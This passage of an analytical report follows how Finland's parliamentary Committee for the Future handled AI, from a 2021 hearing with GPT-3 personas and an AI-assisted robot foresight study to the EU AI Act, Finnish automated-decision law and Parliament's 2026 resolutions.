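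- combining ideas in unexpected ways, to stimulate people's own thinking.

Only the last resembles what the Committee had tried. The argument for it was that AI doesn't understand the text it produces and can therefore combine surprising things, while people tend to stay on familiar paths. The transcripts give little support for this. In response to the falling birth rate, Muskie suggested immigration and Saara suggested making it easier to combine work and family. Both ideas are reasonable, but Finnish politicians had been discussing them for years.

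The opinion's cautious claim about the trial is that different AI profiles can argue differently in a written conversation, as people with different attitudes do. The transcripts show this. The opinion's list of the nine people the Committee consulted in person includes Linturi but not GPT-3.

The Committee also repeated its concern that systems like GPT-3 could hold millions of conversations at once, for example on social media, and that people would find it increasingly hard to tell when they were talking to a machine. The hearing could not test this, because everyone present knew they were talking to an AI. The Finnish language still offered some protection at the time, since GPT-3 could follow questions in Finnish during a rehearsal but answered in English. Current models write fluent Finnish, so the concern is more serious now.

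Yet the opinion proposed nothing to deal with the problem. Its main proposal on AI was an EU programme to develop AI methods for foresight. The final AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This helps with customer service, but people running covert influence campaigns will ignore it.

### An illustration or a test

The press release gave the trial two aims. The first was to show by example how AI handles difficult questions, rather than to find the best possible answers. The trial did this well. The members saw a language model produce fluent, varied and sometimes invented answers a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and anyone can read the full transcripts.

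The second aim was to find out whether AI could supply views and arguments much as human experts do. The design was too weak to show this. No human expert answered the same questions for comparison. The experts had written the characters' attitudes in advance, and nobody checked the facts systematically. The Committee also did not say beforehand what result would count against using AI in this way.

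Linturi's part in the trial makes the second aim even harder to meet. He had co-written the Committee's technology forecasts, and the Committee asked him to organise the demonstration. He rehearsed it, wrote the report on it and appeared in the opinion as one of the experts. Two months later he told the Committee that he routinely discussed his audiences' needs with such an AI before preparing a talk. None of this was hidden, and a demonstration needs someone who knows the technology. He was also open about the unreliable answers. But he was an enthusiast who ran the trial himself, and the Committee had no outside evaluator to test his view that such conversations are useful. The nearest thing was Roos's sceptical chapter in the 2022 book.

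Outside Finland, the hearing became known as an actual use of AI in parliament. Slides by von Lucke (2023), a German professor, list it alongside chatbots for MPs in South Africa and a system for comparing bills in the US House of Representatives. Those are tools for everyday work, whereas the Finnish example was a single meeting.

### The report that AI did not write

The Committee also said in the press release that it planned to commission a report "entirely prepared by artificial intelligence" in the near future. No such report seems to have appeared. EPTA's *The status and uses of discursive AI* describes a Committee project that ran from April to December 2021 and covered both fake humans on social media and AI as a foresight tool. The 2022 book, by twenty human authors, came out two months later. The Committee explains in the foreword that the trial and the debate about it had shown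 the need for a general overview of AI.

*Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025, publication 1/2025) is the closest successor, though AI did not write it, according to its foreword. It applied the Radical Technology Inquirer, with its 20 areas of society, to a single technology: robots that walk on two legs and can use tools made for people. It also aimed to find out whether AI could take over some of the work. Identifying possible effects had always been the most laborious step, because it needed many experts.

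The researchers first used AI to help refine the descriptions of the 20 areas. They then used it to generate, over several rounds, possible effects of the robots in each area, and finally to help assess those effects systematically. EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight* adds that the project was meant to teach the Committee how best to use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages in a set of documents and passes them to the model with the question.

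The most useful lesson was that specific questions worked better than open ones. Open questions produced the most probable and widely known answers, which fits the rather ordinary advice from Muskie and Saara. The results improved when the researchers had the model look for links between the robots and a specific goal in a specific area. Experts then decided which effects mattered.

In manufacturing, the suggested effects included mass unemployment among less skilled workers, a new class division based on who owns robots, and local economic growth from decentralised production. For remote activities, they included better links to isolated regions, emotional attachment to robots that stand in for absent people, and anonymous crime. A common threat across many areas was a growing divide between people with access to the robots' benefits and people without it. The researchers expected the effects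 to appear over the next 5 to 20 years. They also asked what Europe should do if imported robots make decisions according to values that nobody can inspect or change.

Björkroth and colleagues concluded that carefully guided AI had identified effects more comprehensively than experts had in earlier rounds. They don't seem to have had a panel of experts do the same task for comparison, so this conclusion rests on their experience with the method. A language model can also easily make a list longer, and its length doesn't show which effects are likely. The list is best used as a set of questions for MPs to investigate, and would be a poor basis for deciding how many jobs are at risk.

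Linturi and Höyssä, the two people who had rehearsed the 2021 hearing, were among the five authors, so they were again assessing their own method. But the new study was much more careful. It runs to 272 pages, partly because the authors documented how they guided the AI, with the stated aim of letting others assess the method's reliability. It also used AI as Linturi had wanted in 2021, for preparatory work before people make their judgements.

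The use of AI has since grown. In the foreword, Ville Vähämäki, who chairs the Committee's steering group on technology foresight, proposed using AI to update the full list of 100 technologies in 2026. Most of the forecasting work that year involved AI, despite the doubts he, Linturi and Höyssä had expressed in 2022.

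## How the Committee's conclusions reached Parliament's decisions

Parliament sometimes makes a decision the Committee for the Future wanted without having been influenced by it. A ministry, another committee or the European Parliament may have wanted the same thing. There is good evidence of influence if the decision refers to the Committee's work or adopts an idea that nobody else was promoting when the Committee took it up.

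### EU policy on AI

The two opinions on EU policy offer little evidence of either kind. In both, the Committee agreed with the Government and added points of emphasis. The ministries' own work is enough to explain why Finland got some of what it wanted in the AI Act, such as a clearer definition of AI.

The Committee's additions are a better test of its influence. In 2018 it wanted an ethical review of every EU project on AI, and in 2021 it asked for European ownership of user data and a policy built around support intelligence. The final AI Act contains none of these. The Act does give people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, which is close to the Committee's 2018 demand for transparency. But the European Parliament added that right during the negotiations, and many others had also asked for transparency.

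Timing may be part of the problem, since the Committee finished its opinion on the AI Act seven months after the Commission published the proposal. According to Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), the Committee's latest report to Parliament, the Grand Committee has since suggested that Parliament and the Government could discuss EU policy earlier, as soon as major reports commissioned by the Commission come out. It also wanted Finland to use the Government's Report on the Future more systematically when trying to influence the EU, which implies that such work has had limited effect so far.

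### Automated decisions by Finnish authorities

Finnish authorities were making automated decisions before Parliament had passed any general law on them. In 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, found that the Tax Administration's automated decisions lacked the legal basis that the Constitution requires. The Constitutional Law Committee raised similar objections to bills that would have let the immigration authority decide cases automatically, and it called for general legislation. The Constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their actions, and it was unclear which official was responsible for a decision made by a computer.

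The resulting legislation took effect in May 2023. An authority may let a computer decide a case only if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The computer must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes a model that learned its rules from data. The authority must state in the decision that it was automated, and the person concerned must normally be able to ask for a correction free of charge. The authority must also document the system, check its quality and publish the decision to start using it.

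These rules largely meet the Committee's 2018 demand that people learn the basis for a result. However, constitutional review created the pressure for them, and the argument rested on officials' liability rather than on forecasts of technology. The Committee heard officials from eight ministries in 2018, but none from the Ministry of Justice, which drafted the law.

### The debate of September 2024

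Parliament held a plenary debate devoted to AI on 17 September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT came out. Timo Harakka, a Social Democrat who was the Committee's deputy chair by 2026, had proposed it. It was a topical debate, which lets MPs put their views to ministers but doesn't lead to a decision by Parliament.

Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 86/2024 rd* (2024) records that Harakka opened with a survey in which each G7 country chose five benefits of AI from a list. All seven chose higher productivity, and none chose ending hunger and poverty. The danger they feared most was false information. Harakka also warned that power over data was gathering with the big American platforms and China, which Harakka called "the casino and the barracks".

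Other MPs were more concerned about growth. Mika Lintilä of the Centre Party, who had started Finland's first AI strategy as a minister in 2017, said the country would never lead the development of AI because it lacked the money, but could lead in applying it. Sinuhe Wallinheimo of the National Coalition Party thought the EU was probably regulating AI too much. Mika Poutala, a Christian Democrat, asked for a new national strategy under parliamentary leadership that would continue from one government to the next.

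Two speakers used the Committee's term "support intelligence". Olga Oinas-Panuma of the Centre Party suggested it as a better name for AI, which in her view only draws on existing knowledge. Minja Koskela of the Left Alliance wanted AI to assist artists and writers instead of replacing them. The term may have come from the Committee, though neither speaker said where it came from. Neither used it to mean AI that citizens control themselves, which was the point of the Committee's proposal.

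Nobody mentioned the Committee's forecasts or opinions in the 45 minutes before the ministers replied. Five of the speakers were members of the Committee by 2026, including Ville Vähämäki, who had promoted the forecasts for over a decade.

### The 2025 bill on supervising AI

Parliament began work on the bill that supplements the AI Act (HE 46/2025) on 14 May 2025. Under the plan described in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 50/2025 rd* (2025), ten authorities would share supervision of AI systems, including the Data Protection Ombudsman and the transport and communications agency Traficom. A new board attached to Traficom would impose fines above €100,000. The authorities estimated that the work would cost about €5 million a year once fully under way, plus about €2 million to set up, but the Government provided no new money for the first stage.

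Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Social Democrat who had worked on the Act in the European Parliament, thought this was a mistake. She argued that companies would put off using AI if they could not get advice, and that a lack of resources would then hold back growth more than regulation did. The minister of economic affairs, Wille Rydman, was more worried that the EU would regulate itself out of AI development. Kumpula-Natri also urged the Government to start examining how authorities could one day use AI in their decisions. Such use would raise the same questions of constitutional law and officials' liability that simpler automation had already raised.

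Parliament sent the bill to the Commerce Committee and asked for opinions from the Constitutional Law Committee, the Transport and Communications Committee, and the Education and Culture Committee. It did not ask the Committee for the Future, and no speaker objected or referred to that committee's earlier work on the Act. The law took effect at the start of 2026, five months later than the Government had planned.

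The choice of committees is easy to defend, since most of the bill dealt with the powers of particular authorities. But the Committee had argued in 2018 that public bodies need their own expertise in algorithms, and the bill gave ten of them new duties without new funding to acquire that expertise.

### Preparing the 2026 report

The Committee's best chance to bring AI to a vote came with the first part of the Government's Report on the Future, which contains four scenarios for 2045, including one in which technology giants dominate the world. Parliament invited sixteen other committees to comment, and seven did. Of the four committees that had received the AI bill a year earlier, only the Education and Culture Committee commented.

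The Committee heard general assessments of the Government's report in autumn 2025. Members then picked seven themes for closer study, including the threats and opportunities of AI. They wanted to know how AI might influence people's thinking and what would happen as autonomous AI agents became common. They were also concerned about jobs for young people.

Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026), the minutes of the AI hearing on 25 February 2026, lists three speakers:

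- Juhani Eronen of the National Cyber Security Centre
- Heidi Hanhijärvi of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats
- Anna-Mari Wallenberg, who leads a research consortium at the University of Helsinki.

The National Emergency Supply Agency and CRITICAL, a research project on young people's critical reading, sent written statements. The whole meeting lasted 80 minutes and included other business, such as Harakka's account of an AI summit in Delhi the week before. Only four members were present for the roll call, too few for a quorum, but ten attended at least part of the hearing.

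In 2021 the Committee had relied mainly on computer scientists and engineers. This time two of the three speakers worked in security, and the Committee acknowledged that its hearings had concentrated on threats and produced few examples of AI influencing people for their own good. It again heard neither the Data Protection Ombudsman nor a civil rights organisation.

### Hostile influence and AI agents

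The experts described several ways of manipulating public debate with AI. Deepfakes are getting cheaper and take less skill to make. Manipulators can also bury useful information under masses of repetitive or empty text, which the Committee calls "AI sludge". They can use models of human behaviour to predict how groups will react, and personal data to fit a message to one person's tastes and prejudices, which makes the message harder to notice and resist. Researchers have found that even a short conversation with a chatbot can persuade a voter to switch candidates, especially if the chatbot is polite.

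The finding about voters comes from research, but the Committee says only that someone may already have fed language models large amounts of material serving Russian and Chinese interests. It gives no example from a Finnish election.

The experts also said that authorities can defend against disinformation by using AI to detect it as it spreads, map campaigns and analyse networks of accounts. They added that clear labels on AI-generated content could be an effective way to meet the AI Act's transparency requirement. These suggestions go further than the Committee's 2021 opinion on EU foresight, which contained no proposals for dealing with machines that pass for people.

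AI agents could make public services easier to use by letting citizens get help at any hour through a single conversation, without knowing which office handles what. But the experts asked whether the manufacturer, the company that built the agent into a service, or the user would be liable for a decision an agent made on its own. The 2023 legislation gives part of the answer for formal decisions by authorities, because it allows them to be automated only with rules that people have written in advance. Liability is harder to settle when an agent sends someone to the wrong service or fills in an application badly.

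One expert described a scenario for 2035 in which businesses and authorities depend on long chains of cloud services, AI models and coding agents. If a few large suppliers dominate, one failure or one company's decision could disrupt dozens or hundreds of processes at once. The Committee had warned in 2018 against authorities depending on opaque systems bought from elsewhere. In the new scenario, even a system its owner understands can be dangerous to depend on, because the fault may lie with a supplier further up the chain. The expert therefore wanted society to invest in its general ability to recover, as well as in the security of each system.

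### Work and inequality

The Committee received evidence that in the United States, employment among people early in their careers had fallen by 16% in occupations exposed to AI, but no such effect was visible in Finland or Denmark. The expert explained that Finnish companies may be slower to adopt AI, so the effect could still come. Young people have traditionally learned a trade by doing routine tasks, and if AI takes over those tasks, they may lose this stage of learning on the job.

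In its own conclusions, the Committee mentioned the American trend and the fear that it would spread to Finland, but left out the finding that it had not. Anyone who reads only the conclusions therefore gets a gloomier picture than the evidence supports.

The Employment and Equality Committee had looked at work more thoroughly. It heard from trade unions and the offices of the Ombudsman for Equality and the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, which partly made up for the Committee for the Future's narrow choice of witnesses. Its opinion, Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto TyVL 1/2026 vp* (2026), cites a 2025 survey in which about half of Finnish companies with at least ten employees said they used AI. The users were mostly managers and specialists. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of specialists grew by almost a third, while the number of office and customer service workers fell by more than a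 quarter. These employment figures end before ChatGPT could have had an effect, so they show the effects of digitalisation in general.

That committee feared that the workforce would divide into digital pioneers, people who just cope and people who drop out. It also insisted that AI must not lead to inappropriate surveillance of workers or violate their privacy, and that algorithmic management, where software directs people's work, must not discriminate.

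The Committee for the Future's report repeated the three groups and made a general remark about managing risks fairly, but left out surveillance, privacy and algorithmic management. In 2018 the Committee had itself described algorithms as a new kind of authority that assigns people their next job. Eight years later, another committee sent it a more concrete version of the same concern, which the Committee for the Future did not pass on to Parliament.

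### The resolution on AI

The Committee completed its report on 22 April 2026. In its conclusions, it expected rapid technological change to bring unprecedented growth in productivity, but also threats to social peace and a new division between those who benefit and those who are left out. It thought rivalry between great powers would make it hard to reach international agreements on the risks. It also wanted to promote AI that helps contain ecological crises and improves welfare around the world.

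Of the eight resolutions that follow, only the third mentions AI. It asks the Government to improve preparedness for the challenges of AI-driven change and, more generally, for uncertainty and constant overlapping crises. The fifth, which covers AI without naming it, asks the Government to secure Finland's competitiveness in skills, new technology and sustainable growth driven by innovation.

The AI resolution contains no measure, deadline, budget or responsible ministry, so almost any government could claim to have followed it. The Committee could have asked for more definite steps raised in the hearings, such as labelling AI-generated content or teaching students in upper secondary and higher education how to direct AI and check its output.

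No member attached a dissenting opinion. Harakka told the plenary in May that the Committee had never voted in its 32 years (Eduskunta, *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd*, 2026). A text that everyone from the Left Alliance to the Finns Party has to accept tends to use general wording, but the same members agreed on two quite specific resolutions. One changes when the Government publishes each part of its Report on the Future, and the other calls for a law on responsibility towards future generations. The Committee had promoted the idea of such a law since 2024, but it had no comparable proposal on AI.

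### What Parliament adopted in May 2026

Parliament adopted all eight resolutions on 27 May 2026, after a debate of about an hour that few MPs attended. Anna Kontula, the Committee's chair, said that AI could increase inequality, unsettle the labour market and make hostile influence possible, and that preparing for it was urgent. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo did not mention AI, but he supported the new timetable for the Report on the Future and thought the law on future generations was at least worth studying.

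Eeva-Johanna Eloranta, a Social Democratic member of the Committee, asked who controls data and who owns the algorithms. She said that the state must understand even the technology it buys from private companies. The Committee had made a similar demand in 2018. Members still hold this view, but the resolutions Parliament adopted that day do not include it.

That morning the Committee had also published the third full round of its technology forecast, made with the help of AI. In its April report, the Committee had already named the three technologies expected to most change how value is created over the next 20 years: worldwide broadband, AI agents that work together, and reliable AI systems. Vähämäki told Parliament that a small country could use the forecast to choose where to focus its efforts.

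Earlier resolutions have had mixed success. In the previous term, Parliament asked for changes in how the Government prepares the Report on the Future. The ministries then produced the new one together, and experts told the Committee that the Government had followed Parliament's wishes well. But Krista Mikkonen, a Green member, said that when the Committee asked ministries about its past resolutions, some did not know about them. The Committee can thus show much more influence over how the Government studies the future than over what individual ministries do afterwards. Action on the AI resolution depends on the ministries. The Government's first account of its response is due in 2027, the year of the next parliamentary election.

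### A right to be consulted

Parliament does not have to consult the Committee on a bill about AI, and in 2025 it did not. A formal right to be consulted on bills with major technological effects would ensure that, when Parliament writes such laws, it hears from its own technology assessment committee, which has forecasts going back to 2013. The committee in charge of the bill would also have to consider a written opinion rather than rely on individual MPs to remember what the Committee had said years before.

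The main argument against a right to be consulted is EPTA's warning that the Committee would lose its character as a think tank if it took on routine legal work. Such a right also wouldn't oblige anyone to follow the Committee's advice. The Committee gave an opinion on the AI Act in 2021, and its most distinctive proposals were not taken up. It would also need to hear from lawyers and the people a law affects, because its opinion on a bill would otherwise be of limited use.

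Some parliaments have set up specialised committees instead. Harakka mentioned a digital committee in Germany and an AI committee in Ireland, and compared creating them to creating a committee for the combustion engine during the industrial revolution. He wanted technology to be considered together with its effects on society, health and the environment.

The Committee's members are also seeking influence through a joint bill on responsibility towards future generations, which would oblige the Government to consider the long-term effects of its decisions. All the party groups on the Committee are preparing it together. They also want the Government's broad analysis of the future to come out about a year before each election, so that parties can use it in their manifestos and in coalition talks. This could matter more for AI than a right to comment on bills, because the government programme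 agreed in those talks largely determines which bills and budgets the ministries prepare. But the first analysis on the new timetable would appear around 2030, and the Committee wrote in April that AI's abilities are changing from month to month.
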